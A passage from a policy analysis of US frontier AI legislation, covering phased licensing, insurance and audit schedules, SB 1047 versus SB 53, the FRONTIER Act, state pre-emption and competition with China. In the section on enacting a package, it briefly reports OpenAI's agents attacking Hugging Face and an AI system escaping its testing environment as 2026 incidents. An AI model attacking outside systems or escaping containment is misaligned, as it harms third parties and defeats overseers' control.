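Sometimes the parts of a package depend on each other in a circle, so nobody can go first. In a full package, the licensing office wants proof of insurance before it lets a developer release a model. The insurer wants an audit before it sells cover, and the auditor needs a standard to audit against. The people writing the standard need experience of how models behave in use, but developers can't put a new model into use without a licence.

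Models already on sale provide some of this experience, which is a good reason to leave them on sale when the law takes effect, unless a particular model is dangerous. But they can't provide much evidence about abilities that only newer models have, so the law also needs a way to break the circle.

A provisional licence would let a developer release a model before meeting every condition. The developer might have to keep the model on its own servers, limit the number of users and report problems weekly. The licence should expire after a year and be renewable only once, or the provisional system could become permanent. A provisional licence would not suit a model whose weights the developer wants to publish.

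The government could also sell insurance until private insurers are ready, but it should charge enough for them to compete. If the public price started at 8 percent of the policy limit and rose by two points a year, it would reach 12 percent in the third year, above the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects private insurers to charge. The statute should also set an end date for the public insurance, although Congress has repeatedly renewed its insurance for rocket launches, which was meant to be temporary.

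Another way to help insurers is to start with a small requirement and raise it as the market grows. Specialist insurers currently offer up to $50 million per customer, so a law that immediately required $2 billion in coverage would probably prevent the licensing system from starting. A law could instead start at $100 million, which two or three insurers might share.

The heaviest duties could apply only to models with particular abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. Less dangerous models could then reach the market and provide experience. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even release, which is why governments use computing thresholds instead. Ball notes, however, that many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning"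 models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run. A law could use computing to decide who must secure and test a model, and the test results to decide whether its release needs a licence.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the circle, because its IVO requirement takes effect only once an IVO is available. To keep that from being delayed indefinitely, the Act could have government staff do the assessments if no private verifier is available after 18 months.

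### A schedule for 36 months

The schedule below is for a package of reporting, security, verification, licensing and insurance requirements, with months counted from the day the law takes effect. It assumes that the authority publishes an interim standard by month 9 and approves the first verifiers by month 12.

| Month | What begins | Sign that the stage is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reports of incidents and notice of large training runs | Journalists or researchers reveal serious incidents that developers hadn't reported |
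| 6 | Basic security; a stricter standard follows at month 12 | Testers hired by the authority manage to reach model weights |
| 18 | Outside verification of safeguards | Developers wait over 60 days for a verifier, or two verifiers reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards |
| 24 | Provisional licences for new models | More than a fifth of reviews are late |
| 30 | $100 million of insurance | Only the government sells cover, or careless developers pay no more than careful ones |
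| 36 | Full licences, with $500 million of insurance | Most new models still have provisional licences |

Reporting comes first because it needs little more than a form and a few people to read the answers. It also produces evidence for everyone who acts later. By month 30, for example, an insurer would have 27 months of incident reports.

Security comes next because nobody can reverse a theft, and a developer can secure a model without knowing everything it can do. The basic measures could include limiting access to the weights and recording each use. For the stricter standard, Belfield suggests building on five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. He reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A drafter would need to find out how much companies have improved since then before writing the month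 12 deadline into law.

The interim standard could start from the developers' own published frameworks, with a few minimum requirements added. Verifiers would find out which parts were too vague to check, and the authority could revise those parts before the first licensing decisions. For the first six months, a bad assessment would lead to a correction plan rather than a fine, because the verifiers would still be learning too.

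The provisional licence comes before the insurance requirement so that insurers can see how licensed models perform before developers have to buy cover. By month 30, insurers could examine the verifiers' reports and six months of results from those models. At Trout's highest rate, $100 million in cover would cost $10 million a year and $500 million would cost $50 million. For a company just above the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, those premiums would be 3 percent and 15 percent of annual AI spending. Such a company may need to stay at $100 million in cover for longer. After month 36, once Congress knew what insurers were willing to sell, it could consider the $2 billion that Trout recommends.

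Belfield's proposal follows a similar order, with notification and risk assessment first and permission to release last, but gives no dates. Phased implementation is also one way to spread costs and benefits, according to *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981), a study of ten environmental laws.

The later stages depend on each other. The authority needs to write the standard, approve verifiers, receive their first reports, issue provisional licences, wait for insurance to go on sale and issue full licences. If each of these six steps is 90 percent likely to take no longer than planned, and nobody can make up lost time, the chance of finishing by month 36 is again 53 percent. The chance of reaching provisional licences by month 24 is 66 percent.

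A sensible statute would therefore say in advance what happens after a delay. Three months before each stage, someone outside the authority, such as Congress's auditors, could publish a report on whether the signs of failure had appeared. If they had, the authority could postpone the next stage once, by up to six months, but duties already in force would continue. Developers waiting for a verifier could get individual extensions, as the railways eventually did. With a 90-day extension, Tern could have released its model on 1 March and submitted the audit on 2 April.

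### If capabilities outrun the schedule

The strongest objection to this schedule is that AI changes so quickly that, after 36 months, the authority might have an excellent system for licensing models that no longer matter much. Ball wrote in 2025 that any expensive AI capability was likely to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million when the law takes effect would cost $100,000 when full licensing begins, and many companies and criminals could afford it. The frontier would also have moved. Belfield thinks the largest training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, a model from 2023. If growth were steady, that would mean a roughly fiftyfold increase in 36 months.

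Some duties should therefore start at once. The best candidates are those that don't need an auditor, an insurer or a finished standard, and that a developer can't make up for missing. The law could require incident reports, notice of large training runs and basic security within the first 30 days. Developers should also have to keep records of tests and security failures from the beginning, so that auditors and insurers can study them later. If each of these four duties is 98 percent likely to start on time, the chance that all four do is 92 percent. The early rules will be crude, but they won't delay a release.

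From the first day, the government should also have an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The law could bring the licence forward based on test results. If a model exceeded a published limit for cyber or biological abilities in month 10, its developer would need a provisional licence then, and government staff would do the review. If a review takes ten people 60 working days, as assumed earlier, an office of 20 could handle two models at a time. It could not handle every release, so the limit would have to be high.

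Some people would go further and ban new frontier releases until the whole system is ready. An earlier estimate put the cost of delaying a new model by a month at about $365 million for a company of Anthropic's size. For five such companies, a year's delay would cost about $22 billion. To be worth that cost, the ban would have to lower the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 2.2 percentage points, or of a $100 billion one by more than 22 points. The real cost would probably be higher, because long delays do more damage per month than short ones and customers would also lose. Someone who expects models to have catastrophic abilities within months could reasonably accept that cost, but only if the government used the year to hire reviewers and write the standard. Otherwise the ban would mostly postpone the danger, because developers would release the same models a year later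 with no better checks.

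## Getting a package enacted and keeping it in force

The 36-month schedule depends on legislators passing the law and leaving it in place for at least three years. California's legislature sent two frontier safety bills to the same governor, so comparing them is a good way to learn which duties make a bill hard to enact.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The table draws on CSIS's comparison.

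| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers and outside auditors | Developers |
| Size test | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, with a lower test for fine-tuned models | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to carry one out | Nothing |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | Nothing |
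| Outside audit | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | $1 billion |

SB 53 kept the safety framework and the whistleblower protections. Legislators added a compulsory outside audit in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached the governor.

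Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 is open to the same objection. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test, so if anything it covers fewer developers. An early version would have required the attorney general to propose rules for smaller developers if they turned out to be dangerous, but legislators dropped that provision. The objection in the veto message therefore can't fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53. His decision probably had more to do with the duties that SB 53 left out, since industry had strongly opposed SB 1047 and even some critics of earlier state bills found SB 53 sensible.

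By then Newsom also had political cover from an expert report he had commissioned after the veto. The report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. SB 53 covered transparency and whistleblower protection but not outside evaluation.

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In 2023 it openly advocated licences for powerful models, when no legislature was close to requiring them. In September 2026 it supported a federal requirement for outside audits for the first time, according to CBS News, though it endorsed only parts of the FRONTIER Act.

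### Do only modest bills pass?

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those close to what companies already do have become law. New York's RAISE Act fits this pattern because, before it became law, it lost its audit requirement, whistleblower protections and a duty not to release high-risk models. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because other states quickly moved towards its final text.

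The sample is small, however. Of the six state bills that CSIS compared, three became law, two were still pending, and one, SB 1047, was vetoed. Illinois has since enacted a compulsory audit, a requirement that California and New York removed.

Even a modest bill can fail, as Utah's HB 286 did. It was about as modest as SB 53, with a published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection. A House committee approved it without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The dispute evidently didn't end the political career of the bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, who later unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

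A modest bill has fewer opponents, but one determined opponent with enough influence can still stop it. A drafter should therefore find out who can block the bill and which duties they would block it over. Removing duties that none of those people object to weakens the law without making it easier to pass.

The incidents of 2026 have changed what politicians propose. CSIS found that the shutdown requirement had disappeared from the newer state bills. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and a FRONTIER Act that would give the federal government power to stop a model. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen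 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Federal law has changed much less. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in the spring, officials reportedly drafted an executive order requiring a 90-day review before release. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) reports that they shelved it in May after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order President Trump signed in June shortened the review to 30 days and made it voluntary. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, just after he had said on television that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

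### Splitting the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its four parts covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. As many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over parts of it. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of finishing its share in time, there would be only a 17 percent chance that all eight would.

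The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was still too broad for one committee, so the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena first reports that the Science Committee cleared all 11 bills in July, but later says it cleared only the bills assigned to it.

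Splitting made the safety rules move faster. The sponsors introduced them seven weeks after the draft, and in that time they cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. They also narrowed the pre-emption clause. The draft would have barred any state regulation of AI model development for three years, whereas the July bill bars new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Splitting won no new sponsors, because all six members who introduced the bill had backed the draft.

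The FRONTIER Act left out the draft's whistleblower section, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the best-designed part of the draft. The bill gives employees a channel for reporting incidents to the government, but nothing in it stops their employer from firing them for doing so. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the federal evaluation centre from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act creates a new under secretary but provides no money for the office.

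The draft's safety duties and its freeze on state laws would have expired together after three years. According to the commentary, nothing in the July bill links the duties to the freeze. If a court struck down the transparency duties, perhaps on free-speech grounds, states might still be unable to impose their own. Adding one sentence that ends the freeze whenever the matching federal duty ceases to apply would fix this.

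Splitting a package into separate bills also removes opportunities for trades. A member who mainly wants money for worker training has a reason to vote for a combined bill but not for a separate safety bill. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors may have to start again.

The new Congress could avoid some of the trouble over committees by creating a special committee for AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled this out, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A drafter should probably assume that the existing committees will stay in charge, and check early which of them has a claim on each duty.

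### Counting votes in the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The table shows how many Republican votes a safety bill would need if every Democrat supported it and everyone voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
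| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, since Josh Hawley has already co-written a stricter bill than the FRONTIER Act. Overriding a veto would take the votes of a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and nearly a fifth of the House's. Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stronger rules, thinks getting those votes would be pretty hard at today's level of concern unless Congress weakened the bill until it was of little use.

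Trump would probably veto a demanding bill. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. But his administration has wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws since at least 2025, so he might accept light safety requirements in a bill that broadly overrides them. Many Democrats would consider that a bad trade.

Public opinion favours regulation. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want safety rules even if the rules slow development. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters. Those voters may not all want a mandated safety package, because some may care mostly about electricity prices or a building site near their home.

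Wiblin suggests ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass narrow measures with very broad support, such as a requirement to protect model weights from foreign theft. It could also add provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties are already trying this with limits on chip exports, and both Johnson and Jeffries have voiced support. Money for reviewers would fit well in such a bill. The 98 reviewers in the earlier staffing example would cost about $29 million a year, and they would already be in place to run a licensing law passed later.

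The Senate can also question nominees for AI-related posts, and either house can make company staff testify under oath. Drafters could use these hearings to learn what companies already spend on safety or how long their tests take, though the hearings impose no duties on developers.

Wiblin expects it will take another incident, at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, to win over Trump or produce enough votes to override a veto. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. The train control law's unrealistic deadline shows why early drafting matters. A bill that already had realistic dates and a tested standard would be much safer to pass in a hurry.

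Comprehensive legislation doesn't look imminent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a Washington conference on 1 December where a state lawmaker, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate discussed its prospects. The lobbyist expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Neither the lawmaker nor the privacy advocate expected a law within a year.

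### The dispute over state law

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

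The industry argues for pre-emption on the grounds that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting definitions and duties are especially expensive for small businesses. This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier safety laws, which cover only a few rich companies and have grown more alike. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

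State officials of both parties object to losing their powers. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December conference. He would have Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

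Trahan is now offering a different compromise, a reworked FRONTIER Act. She published a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The new version would replace the pre-emption clause with a federal floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

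A floor would satisfy many of the states but give industry much less reason to support the bill. It might also lose Republican votes, and the bill needs at least four in the Senate. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A 24-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 72-hour one, but it is hard to say whether a state law with monthly public reports and no auditor is more protective than a federal law with a yearly audit. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be easier than ranking them as a whole.

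If Republicans insist on full pre-emption, a drafter could at least keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Under the July bill, the first IVO report might not arrive until two and a half years after enactment. States should be free to require something in the meantime.

### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, and many safety advocates disliked it. thezvi describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, but with stronger pre-emption and transparency and weaker enforcement. He objects that Anthropic was promoting it while Republicans still controlled Congress, which he saw as the last chance to override state laws without giving much in return. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, points out that Anthropic's June framework opposed pre-emption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the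 framework's strongest measures, and he thinks the draft fails that test.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, makes the most serious criticism. He reads the draft as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Only the federal government could then act, and it would have to prove to a judge that nothing less than a halt would work. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Calvin concludes that the country would be less protected than under existing law.

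Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft pretty reasonable and prefers some of its provisions on auditors, including those on their access to information, to the FRONTIER Act's. He also understands why someone might want weak emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly, and Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about that after the June restrictions. But he criticises the lack of government licences for auditors, because without them auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

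Anthropic reasonably fears arbitrary orders, but a quick court hearing after a short federal halt would address that fear while letting states keep the power to stop a model.

### Repeal and postponement

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. It required risk management programmes and impact assessments to prevent discrimination in high-risk uses of AI. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. The state backed down before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires disclosure and gives people a right to human review of important decisions, and only the attorney general can enforce it. EPIC says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

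The European Union kept its duties for high-risk uses of AI but postponed them. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The first set of duties had been due on 2 August 2026, so companies learned for certain only six days beforehand that they had another 16 months. Companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

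Both cases show that a long preparation period gives opponents time to organise before anybody has benefited from the law, though neither concerns frontier safety duties. That risk is another reason to start requiring incident reports and basic security within the first month. Some companies that have paid to comply may even defend the law, since repeal would help competitors that hadn't paid, as the barge owners who had replaced their single-hulled vessels did.

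An authority is also harder to abolish if it is created by statute. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares two bodies that investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by statute, has survived for about sixty years under presidents of both parties. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under an executive order in 2022, did well-regarded work on an attack on Microsoft, but a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation. The FRONTIER Act would establish its under secretary by statute, but with no fixed term, Senate confirmation or guaranteed budget. An administration that disliked the law could keep the office and leave it with nothing to do. Fees like those drug companies pay to the FDA, set by a formula in the statute, would make that harder.

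### Foreign developers, open weights and relocation

According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. That would presumably include a Chinese company that sells access to Americans, but collecting a fine from the company would be harder if it had no American staff or assets.

Many foreign models may also fall below the threshold. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing notable models use, listed only three above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The cost often given for R1, an influential model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is only about $6 million, though that figure seems to leave out much of the work that led up to it. An early version of the RAISE Act would have covered cheap models of this kind if they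 were trained on a larger model's outputs at a cost of at least $5 million. New York removed the clause, perhaps because developers could reach the same result by other techniques. The EU's solution is more flexible because its AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. CSIS recommends that American legislators consider a similar power, which would also address Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

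An order against a foreign laboratory does not affect copies of a model whose weights the laboratory has already published, but the government can still regulate American cloud companies. SB 1047 would have required computing providers to check their customers. A narrower rule could require large cloud companies to stop hosting a model once it was under an emergency order. The companies would not have to do anything until the government issued such an order, but people with enough hardware could still run the model privately.

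A developer can avoid a law that covers only training on American soil by training its models abroad and selling them to Americans. If the law covers anyone who sells to Americans, moving does not help unless the company also gives up its American customers. A licence to train should therefore apply to any model that the developer intends to offer in the United States, wherever it is trained. A developer that keeps its models for its own research could still avoid the requirement by moving, although it would have to find enough chips and electricity abroad.

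### Competition with China

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, made the usual China argument in June. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", and that an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI could make the country lose the race. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* also reports his view that there was very little evidence of the catastrophe people feared. He said this a month before the Hugging Face attack, but he already described Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

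How much a law would shrink the American lead over China depends on what it delays. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and a review delays every new American model by two months. The lead in released models falls to six months and stays there, because developers can train the next model while they wait. If the law stopped all American training for two months every year while China continued, the lead would shrink by two months each year and disappear after four years. A ten-month review like the FDA's would eliminate the lead in released models at once. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against long reviews and repeated pauses by the United States alone, but weak against incident reports or audits that don't delay a release.

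Some safety requirements, such as securing model weights, would help protect America's AI lead over China. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, a developer that releases its models a month sooner but fails to secure them is mostly helping its Chinese competitors.

Chip policy may affect the AI race with China more than any safety duty. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main model involved. Still, after approving sales on that scale, the US government can't easily argue that a two-week audit would lose the race.

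An agreement with China would weaken the argument further, because neither country would fall behind by waiting. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests and verification methods. This work would fall far short of a joint limit on training, but neither government could trust such a limit without a way to check that the other was complying.
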